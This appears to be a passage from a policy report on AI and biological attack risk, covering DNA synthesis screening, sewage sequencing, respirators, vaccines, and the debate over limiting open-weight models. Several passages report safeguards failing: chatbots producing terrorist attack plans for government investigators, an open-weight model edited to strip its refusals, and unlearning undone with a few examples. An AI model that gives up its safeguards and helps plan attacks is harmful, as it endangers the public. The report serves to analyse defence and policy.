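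Attacks may also be rare because few people want to carry them out. The researcher David Manheim told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will spread that expertise so widely that someone eventually uses it in an attack, but nobody knows how many people would be willing to do so.

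Whether a government develops biological weapons seems to depend more on whether it wants them than on how hard they are to make. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead states to start weapons programmes (summarised in Center for Global Security Research, 2026). But once a government has decided to start a programme, AI could make it smaller and easier to hide.

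### Fear of harming one's own side

A contagious disease may spread back to the people who released it. This makes it a poor weapon for an army that wants to take territory, or for a terrorist group that depends on supporters in the same region. This risk may be one of the main reasons nobody has caused a modern pandemic on purpose.

But this restraint works only on people with a side to protect. A doomsday cult, or a person who does not expect to survive, may not care. A government might believe that it could vaccinate its own population first. The Soviet Union worked on smallpox and plague despite the danger. Fear of retaliation is also weaker when investigators may never identify the attacker. These fears also don't prevent accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk, which could have killed people far beyond the city if the germ had been contagious.

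### Which evidence would decide between them?

The most useful evidence on skill would come from a larger trial with current models. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as in the 2025 trial. They should also include people with some laboratory training. If newer models give much better advice but success rates barely change, tacit skill is probably the main barrier. A sharp rise in success would suggest that bad advice had been holding people back.

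A separate trial could test whether participants can plan a project, order harmless substitutes for the materials and complete every step themselves. That would show how much the equipped laboratory contributed to the earlier results. Closer study of past programmes could also help if it can distinguish failures caused by missing knowledge from those caused by secrecy, bad management or poor equipment.

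Laboratory trials cannot measure how many people want to start an epidemic. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement, but it reflects how many other things an attacker would need. The absence of attacks so far cannot settle how likely one is, because a harm that may happen only once leaves too few cases to learn from.

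Any trial can test only the models available when it runs. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the experiment ended, and by then developers had released newer models.

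## Could screening, early detection and protection close the biological gap?

Defenders against a contagious disease can stop an attacker from making the germ, detect the outbreak early, or slow its spread. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) builds a plan around these three stages. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on preventing pandemics, expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic on their own, provided that researchers publicly identified suitable viruses. In 2022 he knew of no credible example of such a virus. His forecast concerns trained scientists, so the novices' poor results in the 2025 laboratory trial do little to test it.

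### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists usually buy custom DNA from specialist suppliers, who can check each order before filling it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others do this. They compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it matches one, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

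Esvelt estimates that screening could reduce unauthorised access to dangerous DNA more than a hundredfold if it is secure and every supplier does it. He co-founded a foundation that develops screening technology.

AI creates a problem for any system that looks for similarity to known threats, because proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and found that the suppliers' screening software missed thousands of the redesigned versions.

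The researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and repair the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on one researcher's website. The screening companies sent out the repairs before the paper appeared, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. In a second trial, the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the engineering news site GlobalSpec reports. Wittmann and colleagues made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

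This is the closest biology has come to handling a flaw the way programmers handle software flaws, and it went well. Friendly researchers found the weakness first, and suppliers could install the fix without waiting for a factory or a clinical trial. But a 3% miss rate matters more if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of ten different designs had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 26%. The attacker would also have to get nine or ten orders past the supplier's staff without anyone calling the police, so reporting suspicious orders may deter more people than a slightly better detector would.

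The repaired software still starts from proteins already known to be dangerous. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which new proteins might be dangerous is still a significant challenge. AI may help with this too. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

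### Who has to screen?

Until recently, screening was mostly voluntary. Gammack calls it "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks can win orders that another company delays or refuses. Britain faced the same problem with banks that received stolen money. Gammack's company would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same screening costs, but that does not weaken his argument.

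The United States took the first step in 2024 with a framework for researchers who receive federal money. In May 2025, a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

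- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards and tests the screening tools by trying to get dangerous sequences past them.
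- Screening tools must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could revise it. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier in the American market. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill introduced in January 2026 that would do so. Neither that bill nor a similar House bill had become law when the policy came out.

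The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would include new biosecurity safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that the Act was still a proposal when a committee of Austria's parliament debated it on 7 October 2026. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work on medicines, vaccines and preventing misuse of AI, but setting it up does not require any supplier to screen.

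About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which argues that the US and Chinese governments should discuss screening in their talks on AI. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that many foreign suppliers may start screening without a treaty if they have to do so to sell to American customers. That requirement would give no incentive to suppliers that do not need the American market.

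### How an attacker could avoid the checkpoint

A few suppliers that do not screen can undo much of the benefit of screening. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could evade screening by ordering from one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen, although this makes it harder for honest customers and governments to check suppliers.

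Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA. Under the American policy, a new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out that manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy these back or offer a trade-in (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

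Very short pieces of DNA are another gap in screening. Esvelt told *Science* that attackers might split such orders among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole design. Monrad and colleagues say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new methods of assembling genomes, and that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. They represent a funder that has long championed screening, but they accept that it may one day become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

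Some attackers might not need synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, and germs exist in nature and in laboratory collections. Sentinel Bio has begun a programme on other checkpoints, including companies that do experiments for hire, automated laboratories and the supply of live pathogens. AI cannot give an attacker a way around all of these, but each one needs its own rules and inspectors.

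### Detecting an outbreak that nobody expected

If an attacker gets past the checkpoints, defenders have to notice the outbreak. An ordinary laboratory test finds only the germ it was designed for. Public health agencies in many countries also test sewage, which contains traces of germs from people who have not seen a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a national system for this in 2020 and later began testing samples from arriving air travellers. Most routine sewage tests look for viruses that officials have chosen in advance.

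Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. A computer can then search them for relatives of known pathogens or for any sequence that becomes more common at a steady exponential rate. Esvelt argues that this can reliably detect every biological threat that spreads exponentially. Even if an attacker uses AI to make a virus look unfamiliar, the virus has to multiply to cause a pandemic, and its genetic material becomes more common as it spreads.

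The argument is strong in principle, but detection works only if the germ reaches the places where people take samples and analysts can distinguish it from harmless microbes whose numbers rise for other reasons. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, has studied indoor air as another source of samples and compared sampling methods for detecting outbreaks that spread unnoticed.

Sensitivity depends largely on how much sequencing a government buys. If one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus when 1% of a city's people have caught it in the past week, and analysts need 100 such fragments to be confident, they would have to read a billion fragments. At an assumed price of $1,000 per billion, a daily test would cost $365,000 a year. Detecting the virus when only 0.1% of people had caught it in the past week would take ten times as much sequencing, at $3.65 million a year. If cases double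 every four days, the extra sequencing would detect the virus about 13 days earlier.

These figures are illustrative. The true fraction can vary by orders of magnitude from one sewer or laboratory method to another, and the cost of an early warning varies with it. Laboratories can make sequencing much cheaper by first concentrating the viruses they are looking for, but they are then more likely to miss a virus they did not expect.

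Even a modest gain in time is valuable. With cases doubling every four days, a response that starts a week earlier faces fewer cases by a factor of

2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4.

If people act on the warning, a city that would have had 34,000 cases has about 10,000 instead. But a sequence in sewage does not show how ill the virus makes people, and officials who wait for hospital patients before closing anything or handing out masks may lose the week of warning. They would do better to agree in advance what level of evidence triggers each response.

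### Respirators and cleaner air

The first aim of Esvelt's defence stage is to protect the people who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare, because a society could collapse if they stopped work. He wrote in 2022 that even the best-prepared countries lacked enough protective equipment for most of these workers.

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air. The common disposable type, the N95, removes at least 95% of the particles used to test it, though air leaks in at the edges if it fits badly. A country with 20 million essential workers who each used one a day would need two billion for 100 days. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters take up much less storage space. At $50 each, respirators for the same workers would cost $1 billion, plus spare filters. Esvelt favours powered models, which blow filtered air to the wearer, but says manufacturers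 must make them comfortable enough to wear all day and prove that they work reliably.

Cleaner air protects people who are not wearing anything. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne germs settles at

C = G/(Vk),

where G is the rate at which infected people breathe them out, V is the volume of the room and k is the rate at which ventilation, filters and natural decay remove them. If better filters raise k from one to six per hour, the concentration falls by 83%. This helps less when two people talk face to face, since one can inhale the other's breath before it mixes with the rest of the air.

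Far-ultraviolet light could raise k much further. It has a shorter wavelength than the light from traditional germicidal lamps and barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes, so lamps could run while people are in the room. Esvelt writes that overhead fixtures can reduce germs in the air and on surfaces by more than 90% in seconds, and that the light appears harmless to people. Researchers still know little about the effects of years of exposure, and the lamps can produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms need ventilation. Few buildings have such lamps, and even good filtration is much more common in hospitals than in schools, offices and shops.

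None of these measures has to be perfect to change the course of an epidemic. Say that each infected person infects two others four days later, so new cases double every four days. If respirators prevent 30% of infections, and cleaner air prevents 30% of the rest, each person infects

2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98

others, and the outbreak slowly shrinks. Either measure alone would leave the figure at 1.4, and the outbreak would keep growing.

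An attacker with a better AI model gains little against an air filter, which removes particles whatever genes they contain. But the attacker could choose a germ that spreads in some other way, such as through water or insects, or one so contagious that preventing half of all infections would not stop its spread. If each infected person would normally infect eight others, the same two measures would reduce that number only to nearly four.

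### Drugs that work against many viruses

Broad-spectrum drugs could treat people before scientists have studied a new germ. Doctors already have antibiotics that kill many kinds of bacteria. Viruses are harder to treat this way because they differ more from one another and rely heavily on the machinery of the patient's own cells. A drug that blocks that machinery may work against many viruses but is also more likely to harm the patient.

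Remdesivir shows the promise and limits of this approach. Its developers had already tested it against other viruses, including Ebola, so American regulators could authorise it for COVID-19 in May 2020, seven months before they authorised a vaccine. But it turned out to have at most a small effect on deaths among hospital patients. A stockpile of several different drugs would offer more protection, because an attacker would have to find or design a virus that resisted all of them. However, drugs that only help people who are already very ill do little to slow the spread of a virus.

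### What a vaccine in 100 days would require

In 2020, Britain authorised the first fully tested coronavirus vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. The following year, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, proposed cutting that time to 100 days, and the G7 governments backed the goal. The plan is to develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses beforehand. When a new virus appears, scientists would adapt the nearest prototype, and regulators would already have much of the evidence about its safety.

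AI may help scientists design a vaccine, but most of the time spent developing COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 came after the design stage. Moderna gave the first volunteer a dose 65 days after the virus's genome was published. Most of the remaining time went on trials, in which researchers have to wait to see who falls ill and whether the vaccine has side effects. Prototype vaccines shorten this work only if the new virus resembles one that scientists prepared for, and an attacker might deliberately choose a virus that does not.

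Even 100 days is a very long time if nothing slows the disease. With a doubling time of four days, it allows 25 doublings, and cases multiply by

2^25 ≈ 34 million.

An outbreak that began with 100 cases would in theory reach 3.4 billion. A real outbreak would slow before that, but most of the harm would already have happened. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the Omicron variant of the coronavirus infected half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced. He concluded that a vaccine that took 100 days would be too slow against a virus released in several airports at once.

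This does not make the goal useless, because the vaccine's value depends on what people do in the meantime. The table starts with 100 new cases every four days and shows how many there would be after 100 days if measures such as respirators, clean air and staying at home prevented different shares of infections:

| Share of infections prevented | People infected by each case | New cases in four days, after 100 days |
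|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3.4 billion |
| 40% | 1.2 | About 9,500 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.8 | Fewer than one |

A vaccine that arrives on day 100 can still protect nearly everyone if other measures prevent 40% of infections, but without those measures most people will already have caught the disease.

Manufacturing adds to the wait after authorisation. If the world's factories could make 500 million doses a month, making two doses each for five billion people would take 20 months. Governments would therefore have to keep other protections in place long after the first injections, or build and maintain spare factories beforehand.

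### Which defences work against any pathogen, and why are they underfunded?

Respirators, cleaner air and metagenomic sequencing depend least on knowing the germ in advance, though the first two mainly stop airborne diseases. Isolating infected people also works against many diseases, but it causes a lot of social disruption and works less well if people spread the disease before they feel ill. Screening and vaccines depend much more on what scientists already know, so defenders have to keep updating them as AI helps people design less familiar biological agents.

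Governments can also put general defences in place before an attack, without predicting which pathogen an attacker will use. Wildavsky's case for resilience over anticipation is strong here, but it would fail if a government waited until the outbreak to improvise its defences, because factories cannot produce billions of respirators in a few weeks.

Governments underfund these defences mainly because they are so rarely needed. A pandemic that would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year represents an expected loss of $100 billion a year. A programme that reduced the damage by a fifth would prevent $20 billion of that, so it would be worth funding at $10 billion a year. But the first ten years would probably pass without a pandemic, and opponents could point to $100 billion of spending and warehouses full of unused equipment.

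Companies cannot easily fill the gap. A manufacturer has few customers for pandemic respirators in an ordinary year, and a vaccine against a virus that may never appear has no market unless a government promises to buy it. Government support can also end suddenly. In August 2025, the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA is the technology that let Moderna start quickly on a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020.

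Even the cheapest defences need money every year. The American screening policy gives NIST a lot of work but makes that work "subject to the availability of funding". The biologist Drew Endy told *Science*, as Wang reports, that NIST had little time and might not get the money. Screening software also has continuing costs, because someone has to update it whenever AI tools produce designs it misses.

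Cleaner air has the best chance of avoiding this problem, because it could also reduce colds and flu in years without a pandemic. But landlords would pay for the filters and electricity, while tenants would take fewer sick days, their employers would lose less work and insurers would pay for less treatment. A clean air standard in building codes, like the existing ones for fire safety, would make landlords install the equipment even if people disagreed about how likely an attack is. Replacing equipment in existing buildings could still take decades, while new AI models appear every few months.

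## What do limits on AI models add that downstream defences cannot?

Defences such as cleaner air and faster vaccines take years to prepare, while a dangerous AI capability can spread within months. A limit on AI models might give defenders more time, or might permanently keep the worst capabilities away from attackers. Researchers disagree about which of these a limit can achieve and how much it would restrict people's freedom.

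### Prevent, adapt or delay

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, make the case for prevention. They argue that governments should keep AI that could help build weapons away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They compare AI chips to uranium, which governments can track because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without such material. Governments would record where advanced chips are and stop smugglers, and companies would protect their model weights from theft. Developers would also detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens. The three writers think all countries, even rivals, share an interest in this because none wants terrorists to have such capabilities.

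Kapoor and Narayanan, in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call this approach brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. They also object that it restricts liberty. They consider a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

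Toner agrees with advocates of prevention that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that someone will attempt them. But she rejects indefinite prevention and values limits mainly because they give defenders more time to adapt.

These positions partly overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation only want to delay open releases by a year or two and prevent China from stealing American models, but she thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to prevent proliferation indefinitely.

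### How long can a limit last?

Open-weight models trail closed ones by around half a year at hacking. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international research agenda, puts the lag at three to 12 months, depending on the capability. Kapoor and Narayanan think the gap is at most a few months, and that this delay is the most nonproliferation can achieve.

Companies are free to publish weights today, so the lag shows only how long a capability stays scarce when nobody enforces a limit. An international ban on publishing the most dangerous models might keep it scarce for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that governments could enforce such a ban only by both licensing releases and restricting online access to capable models. A ban in one country wouldn't bind developers in another.

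Chip controls work best against someone who wants to train a leading model, which can take hundreds of thousands of chips, and badly against someone who wants to run a model they have already downloaded. Smuggling weakens the controls further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, far too few for one of the largest clusters but plenty to run or retrain an open-weight model.

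Limits on closed models sometimes fail too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that four leading chatbots all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when prompted by investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, in a test published on 18 November. The article also draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who described using mainstream AI systems to improve the group's operations since 2023. These examples mostly concern conventional violence, so they are weaker evidence about safeguards against biological weapons, where several companies have added extra protections.

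Some of these failures may be due to a lack of effort. The computer scientist Stephen Casper argues in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that developers of closed models can make consistent misuse very difficult if they combine careful training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring for users who keep asking about dangerous subjects. He says some closed models are much less well protected.

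### Do defenders use the time?

A delay helps only if people act during it, and the record so far is discouraging. After seven months of Project Glasswing, seven-eighths of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch. The American policy on DNA screening came out 15 months late.

Someone who favours prevention could conclude that if defenders are this slow, limits must last much longer. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that limits will replace the defensive work, because a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, whereas resilience requires new laws, money, and cooperation among many agencies and organisations. They admit that the American government has been bad at this, which makes their preferred policy harder to carry out.

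Suppose that a country needs 24 months to replace vulnerable control systems, and that a limit on AI models will keep a new capability from attackers for six months. If officials first spend nine months arguing about money, the work will end 27 months after the capability becomes widely available. Extending the limit by six months would reduce this gap to 21 months. Starting the work at once instead would reduce it to 18 months without restricting access to models for any longer. Doing both would reduce it to 12 months.

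Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders have coped with powerful tools before. Fuzzers, programs that automatically test software with huge numbers of inputs, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders paid for most of their development and had better access to the software they were testing. Fuzzing is a good precedent for large software companies, but a weaker one for a hospital that cannot install the resulting patches, and weaker still for biology, where there may be no equivalent of a patch. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that attackers had a temporary advantage in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites.

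The Singapore Consensus now gives defensive work more prominence. The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, developing systems and controlling them after deployment. Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth area in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include faster patching of critical infrastructure, shared reports of serious incidents and worldwide screening of DNA orders. They also recommend filtering training data and testing what open-weight models could do after malicious retraining, so they do not support giving up limits on models. The document lists research priorities but does not estimate how much harm any of them would prevent.

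### How intrusive would enforcement become?

American limits on AI models are still mild. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test to decide which have dangerous hacking abilities, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government serious about stopping a capability from spreading might first restrict open-weight models, then limit access to closed ones, and later require approval for every release or control where researchers can travel. They ask advocates of such limits to say in advance where they would stop. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks American policy is already moving this way, since officials have considered restrictions on open models and given intelligence agencies more influence. He expects governments to take control of dangerous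 AI whatever their critics say, and wants them to choose security measures that also distribute some of the power.

Governments have overreached in the past. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed most of the encryption restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. These reversals weaken the claim that controls always escalate.

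Supporters of limits can argue that tracking the largest shipments of chips would affect few people, and that a successful attack would lead to far harsher laws. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree with the second point, warning that policymakers who neglect resilience may later be forced into more restrictive measures. They note that terrorism with dynamite helped expand government surveillance in the United States. Protecting liberty therefore depends on which policy makes a terrible attack less likely, as well as which one restricts people less today.

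Restrictions can also push people towards less supervised systems. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. Open-weight models are therefore one of the few ways many poorer countries can run AI under their own control. If they lose access, they may depend on a foreign company, turn to smugglers or choose a supplier with weaker rules.

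Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips. A chip could produce proof of what it was running and limit unapproved large jobs, so the safeguard would apply to open-weight models in any country that used such chips. But older chips would lack the feature, and a government could misuse it to monitor legitimate work. Toner sees some promise in similar technology for verifying agreements between the United States and China, but doubts that it would stop terrorists.

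### Is one failure tolerable?

The argument for prevention is strongest where the first failure could kill an enormous number of people. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to quantify this risk with a simple model based on past cases, expert judgements and rates of comparable events. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean an expected 12,000 extra deaths a year, at a cost of about $100 billion.

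The chance of at least one such epidemic in 30 years would rise from about 4% to 26%. Based on these figures, an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people.

We can use the same figures to compare the three positions. A limit that delayed the capability by six months would prevent an expected 6,000 deaths, once. If defenders used the delay to halve deaths in any future epidemic, they would prevent about 7,000 expected deaths every year after that. A permanent limit would prevent 12,000 a year. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are therefore right to want a lasting limit if governments can enforce one, and Toner is right that defenders should use a temporary one to prepare for future epidemics.

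All these numbers depend on the assumed ten-point rise. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no such effect among novices, though later models may help more. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker must also obtain materials and equipment, and that defenders can make these harder to get without restricting AI development. That is a good reason to improve screening, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk would be acceptable, since attackers have several ways around the current checks.

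If AI advances so quickly that several threats arrive together, Toner does not "particularly like our chances", even with her own strategy. In that case, slowing the spread of AI would be valuable even to people who dislike nonproliferation as a permanent policy.

### Which narrower limits survive open release?

Developers do not have to choose between publishing a model unchanged and withholding it. They can remove or restrict particular abilities, but most of the methods stop working once anyone can alter the weights:

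| Limit | Does it survive open release? | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | No, others can remove it cheaply | The model refuses some harmless requests |
| Monitoring users and closing accounts | No, the developer cannot see who uses the model | Less privacy |
| Filtering hazardous text from training data | Mostly, though users can supply the missing text | Less help with the filtered subject |
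| Restricting biological datasets | Yes, if attackers cannot get the data elsewhere | Researchers have to apply and wait |
| Verified access for specialists | No | Identity checks, which may exclude little-known researchers |

Trained refusals are easy to remove. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, on one of Meta's small open-weight models. The original scored 97 out of 100 for refusing requests a terrorist might make. A version someone had altered to cancel the pattern behind its refusals scored about 3. Such changes can take minutes, and Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. However, the nonprofit found almost no evidence that terrorists were using these models.

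Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning hazardous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tests.

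*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites this and later work as evidence that filtering training data is one of the most durable protections available. By contrast, it notes that people have broken leading "unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, with as few as ten unrelated training examples. The Singapore Consensus likewise calls careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release. These endorsements are not fully independent, since Casper was a lead writer of the Consensus and gave feedback on the framework.

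A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Researchers don't know exactly which texts produce which abilities, so a developer may remove too little or far too much. Filtering would be especially difficult for hacking, because a model has to understand a security flaw to repair it.

Filtering still makes a model less useful to virologists. Casper accepts that a model cannot be as useful as possible for legitimate virology without also becoming useful for harmful work. A developer could publish a filtered model for everyone and offer an unfiltered one to approved specialists. This would keep most of the benefits of open weights, but the developer would have to protect the unfiltered version from theft.

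Biological design tools need separate controls because many learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, and the model performed poorly on them. Black and colleagues (2025) later retrained it on sequences from human viruses and recovered a limited amount of the missing predictive ability. Their result shows that filtering a tool's training data protects less if anyone can download the excluded data and add it back.

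Governments could instead restrict the data. They can do little about the many viral genomes that are already public, so a realistic rule would cover new results that reveal how changes to a virus affect its spread or severity. Scientists who develop vaccines and track new variants need these results. If approval for access took two months, a vaccine team aiming to finish in 100 days could lose most of its time, so an access system would need an emergency route prepared in advance.

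Verified access has a similar weakness. It can let trusted defenders avoid the refusals that Hugging Face met during its investigation, but someone has to decide whom to trust. Attackers have already posed as security staff, and a skilled volunteer in a poor country may find it harder to prove her identity than an employee of a well-known company would.

### A threshold that depends on society's defences

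The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. Published in November 2026, it links the decision to release a model's weights to the defences of the society that will receive it. Developers would consider the environment in which people use the model, E; who might cause harm with it, T; and its dangerous capabilities, C. They would compare the resulting exposure to risk, X, with the society's resilience, R. In symbols, the model crosses the threshold if

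X(E, T, C) > R.

Tse and colleagues propose a judgement but give no scale for measuring either side of it. They want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after retraining, because retraining may remove its built-in refusals. An open-weight model would therefore cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

The result puts a model in one of three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model. They should restrict a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders a short head start even if the weights eventually come out.

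The proposal sensibly ties limits to adaptation, because a country that screened every DNA order and patched its hospital systems quickly could safely receive more capable models. But once a model's weights are published, unprepared countries get them too. If a model's exposure is 5 on an agreed scale, its release is acceptable for a country with a resilience of 8 but not for one with a resilience of 3, and both receive the model on the same day.

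A cautious developer would therefore have to use the lowest resilience of any society that the model could harm:

X ≤ min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ).

A rule that judges releases by the defences of the least-prepared country could block nearly every powerful model, because some country will always have weak defences. Judging by average defences would allow more releases but impose the risk on people who had no say in the decision. Even a well-prepared country would remain exposed to an outbreak of contagious disease that began elsewhere. Open weights can also give poorer countries defensive tools, so refusing to publish them might leave those countries worse off in some domains.

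Resilience can fall after a model is released, for example if a government stops paying for outbreak detection. Tse and colleagues accept that nobody can recall a model that later moves into the red zone. Risk can also build up across releases. If each release looks acceptable because it adds only 10% to the existing risk, seven releases nearly double the risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of this cumulative effect, but a review cannot undo the earlier releases.

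Developers would also be judging their own products, and Z.AI benefits when people adopt its models. Other companies don't have to follow the framework. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practices in Europe, the United States, China and Britain, found no common standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly. It also proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on its safety test results. A shared standard would at least make it harder for a developer to justify a dangerous release by pointing to a less careful rival.

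### Predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center tried to make some of these disagreements testable. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one using cyber, biological or chemical means may occur.

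Casper and his colleagues define a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He told the Harvard Gazette that they expect the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks there are credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now", though he is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about hacking. He expects an open-weight model to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

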